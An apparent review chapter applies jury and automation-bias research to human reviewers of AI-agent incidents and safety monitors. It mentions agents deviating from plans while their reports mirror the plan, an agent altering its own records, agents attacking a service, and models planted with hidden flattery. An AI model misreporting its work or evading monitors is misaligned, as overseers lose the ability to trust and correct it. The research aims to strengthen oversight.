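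People who recognise good evidence do not always use it. For *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (2026), Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues recruited about 200 people with doctorates and 200 without. Each read several short criminal cases, along with a summary of memory research that favoured the defendant. The research had either about 10 participants or about 1,000. In the first of two experiments, people with doctorates rated the reliability of the small studies at an average of 43 out of 100 and the large ones at 70. People without doctorates rated them at 53 and 68. Yet neither group's ratings of the defendant's guilt depended on the size of the study, and average guilt ratings stayed close to the middle of the scale.

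This is less irrational than it sounds, because research on how suggestive questions affect memory in general may say little about whether a particular witness is wrong, and many participants probably already believed that suggestive questioning is risky. Still, the result is a warning to companies that test their reviewers by asking them to rate a report's quality, because a risk officer could correctly call a report unreliable and then make the same decision as someone who trusted it.

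### Mistakes with numbers

*Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) describes two opposite mistakes in interpreting percentages, which William Thompson and Edward Schumann set out in 1987. Suppose that a suspect's blood type matches blood left at a crime scene, and that 1% of people have this type. The prosecutor's fallacy is to conclude that the suspect is 99% likely to be guilty. The defence attorney's fallacy is to conclude that the match is worthless because about 1,000 people in a city of 100,000 would also match.

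Both mistakes leave out the other evidence. If that evidence has narrowed the possible sources of the blood to ten equally likely people, including the suspect, the match raises the suspect's chance of being the source from 10% to about 92%. If the police have no other evidence and found the suspect by checking residents' blood types at random, the chance is about 0.1%.

An executive who takes a monitor's false-alarm rate of 0.5% to mean that an alert is 99.5% likely to be real commits the prosecutor's fallacy. An engineer commits the defence attorney's fallacy by dismissing an alert because nearly all alerts are false, even though the agent that triggered it had just opened a file of passwords.

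Kristy Martire and colleagues (2013) studied the weak evidence effect, in which people treat weak evidence of guilt as evidence of innocence. One possible reason is that listeners expect an expert to have something substantial to say, so "limited support" sounds like an admission that the search for evidence failed. A director who reads that the logs give "some support" to the theory of deliberate evasion might become less suspicious of the agent, when they should become slightly more suspicious. Numbers may help. According to Hans, jurors distinguish strong cases from weak ones better when an expert gives a probability than when the expert uses a verbal equivalent.

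### Evidence from machines

Experiments on AI evidence are newer, and few of them measure whether people can tell good output from bad. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two experiments in Japan, each with more than 1,700 people. Participants chose sentences in murder cases after seeing conflicting recommendations from a human judge and an AI system. A later reanalysis, *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, found that mitigating circumstances changed the sentences people chose, but that switching which recommendation came from the judge and which from the AI made no significant difference. Participants therefore did not defer to the AI merely because it was an AI. But neither recommendation was correct or incorrect, so the experiments could not show whether people would notice a bad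 one.

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* comes closer to this question. Participants compared a picture of a criminal with three faces that software had supposedly matched to it. In one task, each face came with a high, medium or low confidence score that the researchers had assigned at random. In another, each came with irrelevant details about the person's life. The researchers found that both kinds of information biased how similar the faces looked to participants and whom they identified. A monitor's score could bias how an engineer reads a transcript in the same way, which is a reason to have somebody read a few transcripts before seeing the scores.

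Reviewers may also have to spot fabricated evidence. In Chaire L.R. Wilson's *Scribo, Ergo Sum*, people distinguished real legal images from AI-generated ones with 70.1% accuracy. The study had only 17 participants, and they knew in advance that some images might be fake. The researchers expect people without that warning to do worse.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) is about how jurors assign fault rather than how they weigh evidence. About a third of its 199 American mock jurors assigned some of the blame for an accident to an AI system. After learning that the system could not legally bear fault, they often moved that blame to the victim and the person using the AI. An incident form with no space for causes inside the model might similarly lead reviewers to blame whoever wrote the agent's instructions.

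American courts may soon have to judge much more of this evidence. According to the National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, a proposed Rule of Evidence 707 would hold machine-generated evidence to the same reliability standard as expert testimony. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) objects that this applies a human standard to a nonhuman problem. Kovera's results suggest that judges have trouble applying the standard even to human experts.

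### Better judgement or more doubt

A remedy can look successful when it has only made people more sceptical. Suppose a company's reviewers accept 70% of sound incident reports and 60% of flawed ones. After a training course, they accept 75% of the sound reports and 30% of the flawed ones, so they have become better at telling the two apart. If they had taken a different course instead, they might have accepted 30% of the flawed reports but only 40% of the sound ones. An experiment that used only flawed evidence would show the same improvement for both courses.

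Lora Levett and Kovera (2008) tested opposing experts, a safeguard the Supreme Court had recommended in *Daubert*. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which a defence expert presented either sound or flawed research. Some also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who either gave an ordinary rebuttal or addressed the defence expert's methods. Jurors who read either kind of rebuttal convicted more often, whether the defence expert's research was sound or flawed. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Kovera explains that the experts' disagreement made jurors doubt that other scientists accepted the research, and then doubt both experts.

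Accounts of this experiment differ on whether the jurors recognised the difference between high-quality and low-quality research. Hans says they did. According to *I Spy with My Little Eye*, their ratings differed only if the opposing expert had discussed methods, and then only marginally. In both accounts, recognising the difference did not lead to better verdicts.

In other studies, opposing experts seemed to help more. In an experiment with 155 mock jurors, acquittals rose when a defence expert explained the limits of an invalid hair comparison. But every juror heard invalid testimony, so the expert may have taught them what was wrong with it or simply made them doubt hair comparison. Hans also describes a study of fingerprint evidence in which a defence expert could cancel out the prosecution expert's effect by saying that the print was too poor to judge or that it ruled the defendant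 out. An expert who discussed the method and its error rates had less effect. Jurors apparently responded more to a rival conclusion than to reasons for doubting the original one.

One type of opposing expert did help jurors tell sound research from flawed research. In a 2015 experiment by Kovera and a colleague, the expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors how each flaw in a study undermined its conclusion. This fits the finding that jurors notice the facts but miss their significance. An alignment researcher who disagrees with an incident summary could do the same by marking up a timeline for the board.

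Cross-examination has helped jurors less consistently. When lawyers asked scientifically informed questions, jurors became better at recognising a missing control group, which is the flaw they are most likely to spot unaided. The questions did not help them recognise an unreliable psychological test or a study that failed to measure what it was supposed to measure.

Instructions from a judge had no effect on verdicts in the hair comparison experiment. In a separate experiment on firearms testimony, limiting how strongly examiners could state their conclusions also made no difference, except with the weakest wording, in which examiners said only that they could not exclude the defendant's gun. Ending an incident summary with a sentence about the limits of monitoring will probably not change many directors' minds either.

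Short tutorials are more promising, although the evidence is thin. Hans cites a few studies in which tutorials helped people understand statistics and scientific causation. A small study found that a Federal Judicial Center video about patents greatly increased viewers' knowledge. Some patent lawyers objected that the video favoured the patent office's view. A company that trains the officials who will judge its incidents would face the same objection.

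Learning more about research methods also does not guarantee better judgment. Wiechert and colleagues gave all participants a glossary and required them to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Although the glossary explained preregistration, the practice of publishing a study's plan before collecting the data, participants rated preregistered studies as no more reliable than others. This was partly reasonable, because preregistration alone does not make a study sound. But the glossary also explained replications and meta-analyses, which combine many studies, and only participants with doctorates gave these more credit than a single new study.

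Hans, the Arizona judge Michael Dann and others tested several aids for jurors in a mock trial in which experts disagreed about DNA from hairs. Jurors understood the evidence better if they had a checklist to guide their decision or a notebook containing the experts' slides and a glossary. Taking notes and asking the experts questions did not help, though both have helped in other studies and this trial lasted only an hour. The researchers measured comprehension, so it is unclear whether the aids made jurors better at rejecting a bad expert.

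Changing how experts present numbers can help people weigh evidence or merely shift their opinions. Hans reports that people find a match more impressive if the chance of a coincidence is given as "0.001" than as "1 in 1,000", though the two are equal, perhaps because people who see "1 in 1,000" pay attention to the 1 and neglect the 1,000. Switching to "1 in 1,000" makes people less impressed by any match, whether the rest of the case is strong or weak.

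Natural frequencies present all the relevant counts from one population, such as 90 real alerts and about 5,000 false ones out of a million sessions, so a reader can see without calculating that most alerts are false. For similar reasons, Hans and two colleagues recommend that experts use tables to prevent the prosecutor's fallacy. Kovera, who testifies about eyewitnesses, has used slides to explain base rates to a court. These recommendations are sensible and come from people who know the research, but they are not experimental results. The format may matter most for people who are uncomfortable with numbers, who are less likely to recognise that "10 out of 100" and "10%" mean the same thing.

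### How far the experiments resemble real decisions

Most participants in these experiments read a few pages alone, and their decisions had no real consequences. Reading the testimony probably did not make them perform worse than they would in court. They could reread it, which jurors usually can't do, and a 2009 study found that the effect of expert testimony about eyewitnesses did not depend on whether the trial was presented in writing or on video.

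The lack of deliberation is a better objection. In the DNA experiment, jurors with less formal education understood the evidence less well at first and gained the most from discussing it. Researchers who watched 50 real civil juries in Arizona found that the members who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence. Those juries also asked experts 257 questions. Only about 6% were about credentials or experience, and a third were about what had caused the injury or loss. Real jurors evidently try to engage with the substance of expert testimony, at least when the court lets them ask questions.

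Real verdicts also look more reassuring than the experiments. Judges in a classic American study would have reached the same verdict as the jury in 78% of trials, and later research found that disagreement was about as common in simple cases as in complex ones. But this agreement shows that juries decide well only if judges do, and the judges in Kovera's study did not notice flaws either. The legal scholar Richard Lempert examined 13 complex trials in detail and considered 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible. In an asbestos trial, the jury wrongly believed that every plaintiff would become as ill as the sickest one. More intelligent jurors might well have made the same mistake, because the plaintiffs' expert had described the disease as progressive and the defence called no witness to explain that it varies.

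Higher stakes may not make people more critical, though they would presumably make people try harder. In *Scientists' Evaluations of Research*, medical faculty and research psychologists assessed short descriptions of flawed studies. They were more likely to overlook the flaws if the study was about an important subject, such as heart disease instead of heartburn. People with real stakes may also want a particular answer. Hans describes an experiment in which law students and state judges rated research on the death penalty more highly if its results matched their own views. In another, people with greater scientific literacy were more biased in assessing information about climate change. An executive who wants a test to resume has a similar motive, and technical training might only give them better arguments for resuming it.

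### What carries over to incident reviewers

Risk officers see many similar cases and can ask questions, which gives them an advantage over most of these participants. Kovera's judges each saw one version of one study, with nothing to compare it to. Wiechert's participants saw four or six cases in a row and responded strongly to the size of the studies. Comparing cases probably helped, though the contrast between 10 and 1,000 participants was also extreme. An officer who has read thirty incident reports is more likely to notice when the next one omits which runs the monitor covered. Companies could make omissions easier to notice by using the same layout for every report and leaving a visible blank where a figure is missing.

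Practice will not correct a mistake that nobody points out, however, and officers often never learn whether they were right to close an alert.

The right to ask questions is useful mainly to people who know which facts matter. Most mock jurors who read that an assistant knew the expected result remembered this but drew no conclusion from it. A checklist could help people draw the conclusion by stating the reason along with the question. "Who labelled these transcripts?" is less useful than "Did the person who labelled these transcripts know what result the team wanted? If so, ask someone else to label a sample." The DNA experiment gives some support to checklists in general, but researchers have not tested this one.

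A company could test the checklist cheaply by copying Kovera and McAuliff's design. It would write two versions of a report on an old incident, one sound and one with a planted flaw, then give each reviewer one version at random, with or without the checklist. It would compare what reviewers decide, such as whether to restart the agent, as well as how they rate the report. A clear answer would require dozens of reviewers or many pairs of reports, so several companies might have to run the test together. If the checklist works, restarts should become rarer among reviewers who get the flawed report and stay about as common among those who get the sound one.

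## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

Like judges and jurors, reviewers of AI incidents weigh evidence that other people have prepared. They also depend on monitors, and a monitor that is usually right can make people less careful with the rest of the evidence. Psychologists have studied this effect for more than thirty years, first in simulated cockpits and more recently with radiologists, recruiters and bankers.

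Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation when other available evidence contradicts it. For example, a risk officer shows complacency by never asking whether the monitor was connected to a run, and bias by trusting a monitor score that indicates no problem when network logs show a break-in.

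Researchers measure these tendencies by giving people an automated aid with planted errors. They count how many people miss an event when the aid fails to flag it, and how many follow a wrong instruction from the aid. Many researchers call both mistakes automation bias, though a missed event usually looks more like complacency.

### Missed events and wrong instructions

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a well-known experiment on automated aids in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched several gauges and a map. Half also had an aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and told them which button to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the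 aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for students who watched the same gauges without an aid. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although they could have seen each mistake by glancing at another part of the screen.

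On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, and those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But the aid alone was right about 88 of them, so the students added almost nothing. A company whose reviewers perform like this is paying for a human check that mostly repeats the monitor's judgment.

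Complacency takes time to develop. In a 1993 paper, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation that failed at a constant rate with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people supervising the constant kind were substantially worse at detecting failures. People who had nothing else to do detected failures very well under both conditions, which suggests that the problem lies partly in how busy people divide their attention. An executive who reads incident summaries between meetings resembles the busy participants, and an automated monitor with a long, steady record may be the hardest kind to supervise.

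### Whether light checking is a mistake

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that much of what researchers call complacency may be sensible. Checking one system takes time away from checking others, so people should rarely check a system that rarely fails. Even someone who checks as often as they should will miss some failures. A missed failure is therefore evidence of complacency only if the person checked less often than the best strategy required, and most experiments never establish what that strategy was.

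In the earlier example of a company with a million agent sessions a week, staff who read the alerts can expect to find a real incident for every nine or ten hours of work. They would have to read unflagged sessions for about 16,600 hours to find one of the ten incidents that the monitor missed, so it would be wrong to call them complacent for leaving nearly all of those sessions unread.

Researchers can answer the objection by deciding beforehand how much checking a task requires. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey did this in 2008 with a simulated industrial process and an aid that diagnosed its faults. They recorded which readings people looked up before accepting a diagnosis and compared these with the readings needed to verify it. People still checked too little by this standard, and those who checked least were most likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

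Skitka's experiment is weaker evidence against the objection. Checking took only a glance, but the students also had to control a joystick, they had little at stake, and relying on the aid improved their overall results. Light checking is harder to defend when the checker's mistakes will harm others.

Moray and Inagaki's argument implies that companies should decide how much checking each kind of alert needs and record whether reviewers did it, instead of treating every missed incident as proof of carelessness.

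### Rare incidents

People also often miss things that seldom appear, with or without an automated aid. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools among other everyday objects in simulated baggage. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose fourfold, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) recounts.

People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study in which people played a game searching for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who sees stolen passwords every week may similarly overlook the rare case of an agent that has altered its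 own records.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) provide the best evidence from real work in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 specialist radiologists. This raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted scan. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a laboratory, where they knew they were in a study, and missed 12% of the same cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed during normal work.

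The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But Evans and colleagues point out that radiologists ought to have been more motivated when they believed the patients were real. The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% against 27%), although this difference was not statistically significant. The pattern suggests that people demand more evidence before reporting something rare. That is often reasonable, because most apparent sightings of something rare are mistakes, but it is dangerous when each miss could be a cancer.

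People may also stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 members of the public and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. People also get used to answering "nothing here" and sometimes do so too fast. These explanations point to different remedies. Shorter shifts might help with wandering attention, but would not help an alert reviewer who sees the evidence clearly and requires more of it than any real incident provides.

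### Frequent false alarms

An alert queue can combine rare targets with constant false alarms. In the example, 21 people sort about 5,090 alerts a week, or about 240 each. Only four of each person's alerts are real, so anyone in that job soon learns that dismissing an alert is nearly always right.

Human-factors researchers use the term "disuse" for neglecting or switching off an automated system. False alarms are a common cause, and engineers often create them by choosing an alert threshold without considering how rare the real events are. Disuse is the opposite of automation bias, but one reviewer can easily show both by dismissing alerts too quickly and trusting the monitor completely when it raises no alert.

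In a 2026 study of breast screening, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system read each scan before a human reader did. In 1,760 readings, the human readers missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of these, but it had flagged the other 13, and the readers dismissed those flags. In seven of the 13 dismissals, readers knew that the flag came from an AI. In the other six, the researchers had concealed this. The numbers are small, but there is no sign that readers dismissed the flags because they distrusted AI in particular.

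Reducing false alarms may therefore make people better at recognising real incidents, as well as saving time. If the company's alert reviewers missed real incidents at the same rates as the radiologists, then with 1.8% of alerts real, they would miss 30% of the 90 real ones and catch 63. If a second monitor with independent errors filtered the queue first, only 172 alerts would remain, and 42% of them would be real. The filter would discard 18 real incidents, but if reviewers missed only 12% of the remaining 72, they would still catch about 63 while reading far fewer alerts. These figures are only an illustration, because miss rates for mammograms may not apply to agents' transcripts.

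### What expertise buys

Experiments can compare novices and experts directly by giving them the same task. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

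In a 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. The right-hand columns of the table show how often readers called a scan unremarkable when the AI had marked something harmless as an aneurysm, and how often they did so when reading the same scans without AI.

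| Readers | Mammograms graded correctly, AI right | Mammograms graded correctly, AI wrong | Brain scans called unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans called unremarkable, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

Experience made almost no difference to the mammogram results when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but they still misgraded most of the scans. False findings in the brain scans had no visible effect on the most experienced readers.

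Both results should be interpreted with caution. Every reader in the mammogram experiment saw a suggestion for every scan, so nobody knows how they would have graded the 12 scans unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the researchers simulated the AI. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time might soon lose its users' trust. The aneurysm study included readings without AI, but its percentages for each group are based on only 30 readings.

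The tasks may explain part of the difference. Some of the AI's false aneurysms were harmless, named anatomical variants, which an experienced reader can recognise as the source of the error. Choosing between neighbouring grades of suspicion leaves more room for doubt, so a suggestion has more influence. If this is right, a security engineer should easily dismiss an alert that flags a routine backup as data theft, but may be much easier to sway on whether an agent's written reasoning shows intent.

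Expertise can also help people diagnose a problem correctly without helping them decide what to do about it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), doctors training in radiology classified breast images and chose what to do next, sometimes with a wrong risk estimate from an AI. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. The reverse, a wrong classification with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. The people with doctorates in Wiechert's experiments similarly recognised weak research without changing their view of the defendant's guilt. Testing only whether incident reviewers can tell if an alert is real would miss errors in what they decide to do next.

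Long experience with a system can even be a disadvantage. In one comparison of airline pilots, the more experienced pilots were more likely to miss events that the automation did not announce. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Reviewers with technical backgrounds should accept fewer wrong alerts, but a company would still have to check their work.

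### Training people to expect failures

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey also tested a form of training. Some participants experienced failures of the diagnostic aid during practice, while others were only told that it could fail. Those who had experienced failures checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. However, the experiment was small and tested people on the same simulated process soon after training.

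Explaining the problem can also help. In another experiment, Skitka gave 144 students the cockpit task with one of three briefings. Students who were told only that they could check the aid's instructions followed 64% of the wrong ones. Those told that they must check followed 55%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Those who also learned about the two kinds of error, and how to prevent them, followed 43%. None of the briefings reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions had no effect on either error.

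Parasuraman and Manzey state in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is consistent with this, since even the best-trained students followed more than two in five wrong instructions. The training also didn't change how many events students missed, which is understandable because people have to keep watching everything when the aid is silent, whereas a wrong instruction gives them something to check. A course for incident reviewers would therefore probably help them more with questioning a monitor's alerts than with noticing what the monitor missed.

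*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. The bursts also increased false alarms, so they had at least partly made people readier to report a target. A company could give reviewers a similar drill before each shift, but it would have to count the harmless runs they stopped as well as the incidents they caught.

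### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the monitor's score cannot have copied it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that someone who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine. He does not test this on people, but he proposes a measure that a company could use:

coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the machine's own mistakes ÷ miss rate on mistakes planted independently of the machine

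Suppose reviewers miss 20% of the incidents that the company planted without regard to the monitor, but 50% of the incidents that the monitor wrongly cleared. The ratio of these rates is 2.5, and it would be 1 if the reviewers and the monitor failed independently. A high ratio does not prove that reviewers copied the monitor, because some incidents are hard for everyone. A better test would compare reviewers who saw the monitor's score first with reviewers who recorded their own judgement first. If the ratio were lower in the second group, the difference would be due to the order.

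Some experimental evidence supports this kind of remedy. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice, including asking for their own decision first. Together, these measures reduced overreliance more than explanations of the advice did. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that asks its reviewers which procedure they prefer may choose a less effective one.

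Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, likewise conclude from earlier studies that explanations do not reliably fix overreliance. They recommend forced pauses before high-impact actions and a box where the person justifies the decision in their own words. The idea is plausible, but they report no experiment on the box, and a busy reviewer could easily paste the monitor's explanation into it.

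### Accountability and a second person

There is only weak evidence that holding people accountable makes them better at supervising automation. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) made some airline pilots accountable for their performance in a flight simulator and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, regardless of the demands placed on them. Feeling responsible may make pilots more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel responsible. The experiment slightly favours the second explanation, since imposing accountability did not help.

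Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. An investigator who asks an on-call engineer why an agent's run continued may likewise get a sincere but inaccurate answer, so a note written at the time would be better evidence.

In Skitka's cockpit experiment, pairs of students missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as students working alone. The second student also had many multiplication problems to do, which may have made the arrangement less effective but is fairly realistic. In Wolfe's experiments, two people searching together for rare targets also did no better than one person searching alone.

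In both cases the two people shared a display, and each could assume that the other was watching. In double reading for breast screening, by contrast, two people read each scan separately. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted test scans did not lead readers to find more cancers than double screening did. Planted cases may therefore be more useful for measuring reviewers' performance than for improving it. The pairs' results suggest that a second signature on an incident form adds little unless the second reviewer examines the evidence separately.

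### Supervising AI decisions

Newer experiments use AI systems whose answers take longer to check than a gauge. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged answers from an AI that they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In one of its two studies, participants used the internet to check long answers from GPT-4, a 2023 model. Some also received a research plan that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its claims. The paper concludes that giving such judges useful assistance is not straightforward. If a monitor guides the investigation of its own alert, its plan may leave out whatever it overlooked.

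The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has run one of the largest experiments on professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under time pressure and decided how much of a loan to repay.

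About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic.

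Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, so their oversight let discriminatory recommendations through. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias, partly because participants overrode it to suit their own preferences. An explanation and a plain warning did not make them more selective.

Some participants may have decided that money mattered more than fairness, rather than trusting the AI blindly. The researchers paid them according to how their chosen applicants had performed, and the discriminatory AI predicted performance more accurately, at about 91% compared with 85%. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. An incident reviewer whose bonus depends on a product launch has a similar incentive, and learning about automation bias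 would not remove it.

The subtitle of EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own account of the research, calls for "going beyond only 'Human' checks". European law still relies heavily on those checks. The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI to enable the people who oversee it to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) objects that this duty falls only on suppliers, although the organisations that use the system control many causes of the bias, such as workload and motivation. Those organisations must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were already experienced in their fields. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, which their employers would have to provide.

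## Studies of people reading the records of AI agents

People who review an AI agent's work often rely on text the agent wrote about itself, whereas students in Skitka's cockpit experiment could check the automated aid against gauges they knew to be right. No published study appears to have given the same agent transcripts to engineers and to the lawyers, risk officers or executives who rule on incidents. The closest evidence comes from studies of software developers, technology company employees and members of the public recruited online.

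### What developers check

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at work, 12 of them daily. Most had programmed for at least seven years. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers put in most of their effort before and after an agent ran. Beforehand, they restricted what it could access and often drafted a plan with it. They rarely watched it work, and most never read its reasoning as it appeared. This was partly reasonable because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, but it would be a poor way to supervise agents like those that attacked Hugging Face over several days.

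Afterwards, the developers used four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another felt safer when two agents gave similar answers, but agreement may be weak evidence if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

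Higher stakes made some of the developers more careful. One approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. Interviews with 17 people can't show how common each habit is, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. But even these experienced engineers deferred to the agent on work outside their own specialty, and a security engineer reading a model's chain of thought may well do the same.

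Trusting the plan looks especially risky in light of *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), which compared agents' plans, final reports and automatic action logs from 5,851 real coding sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Many of these omissions were presumably harmless, since readers don't need a list of every file an agent opened. However, reports were no fuller in sessions that went well than in those that later needed human correction, so a sparse report was not a sign of trouble. The further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. A developer who checks the report against the plan is therefore most likely to be misled when the agent has departed from the plan.

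### Finding mistakes in an agent's record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of people checking an agent that browses the web. In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

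In the second study, participants judged whether an agent's finished answer was correct, using one of three kinds of summary. They rejected 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and a list of the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between the kinds of summary, so the ranking is only suggestive.

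The researchers then built an interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it on another 12 people. It helped them find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent than people using the older display. Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a reason to test new incident dashboards before relying on them.

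An incident summary could still include a list of assumptions, such as "We assume the monitor saw every tool the agent used." A director can question a statement like that, whereas a smooth account of the agent's steps may only make its conduct look sensible.

### Reading a chain of thought

People are also poor at telling which parts of a model's written reasoning influenced what came next. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed single sentences from two models' reasoning about school mathematics problems and had each model write the next sentence again to see whether its meaning changed. Eighty university graduates saw the original sentence and four earlier ones, and had to choose which of the four had changed its meaning when removed.

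The readers chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%, and nobody reached 50%. People with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics did no better than others, nor did people familiar with AI reasoning texts. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of the readers chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

The test is stricter than most of what a reviewer has to do. In one example, the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and removing it made the model start the next step differently. A reader who fails to predict that might still notice a plan to steal a password. The result matters more for claims about causes. If a summary quotes two passages and presents the first as the reason for the second, a director could ask whether anyone has rerun the agent without the first.

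General technical education is also different from experience with model reasoning, so Levy and colleagues did not really compare specialists with non-specialists. Experience does help with the simpler task of telling AI-written articles from human ones. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), non-experts were close to chance at this, while five experts were highly accurate without extra training. But a person can learn to recognise a model's style without learning why the model acts as it does.

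Investigators can also examine the model itself. In *AuditBench* (2026), researchers gave models hidden behaviours, such as flattery or self-promotion, and had an AI investigator look for them. Tools that read the models' internal activity raised its success rate from 40% to 47% on one group of models and made little difference on another. Tools that helped it question the model from outside worked best, and the investigator did slightly worse when given summaries of test transcripts. These tools might help human auditors differently, but the result suggests that regulators shouldn't assume deeper access will make up for poor questions.

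### How often raters agree about incidents

An experiment can mark a reviewer's decision wrong only if there is a right answer, and for many questions about incidents the right answer is whatever qualified people agree on. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

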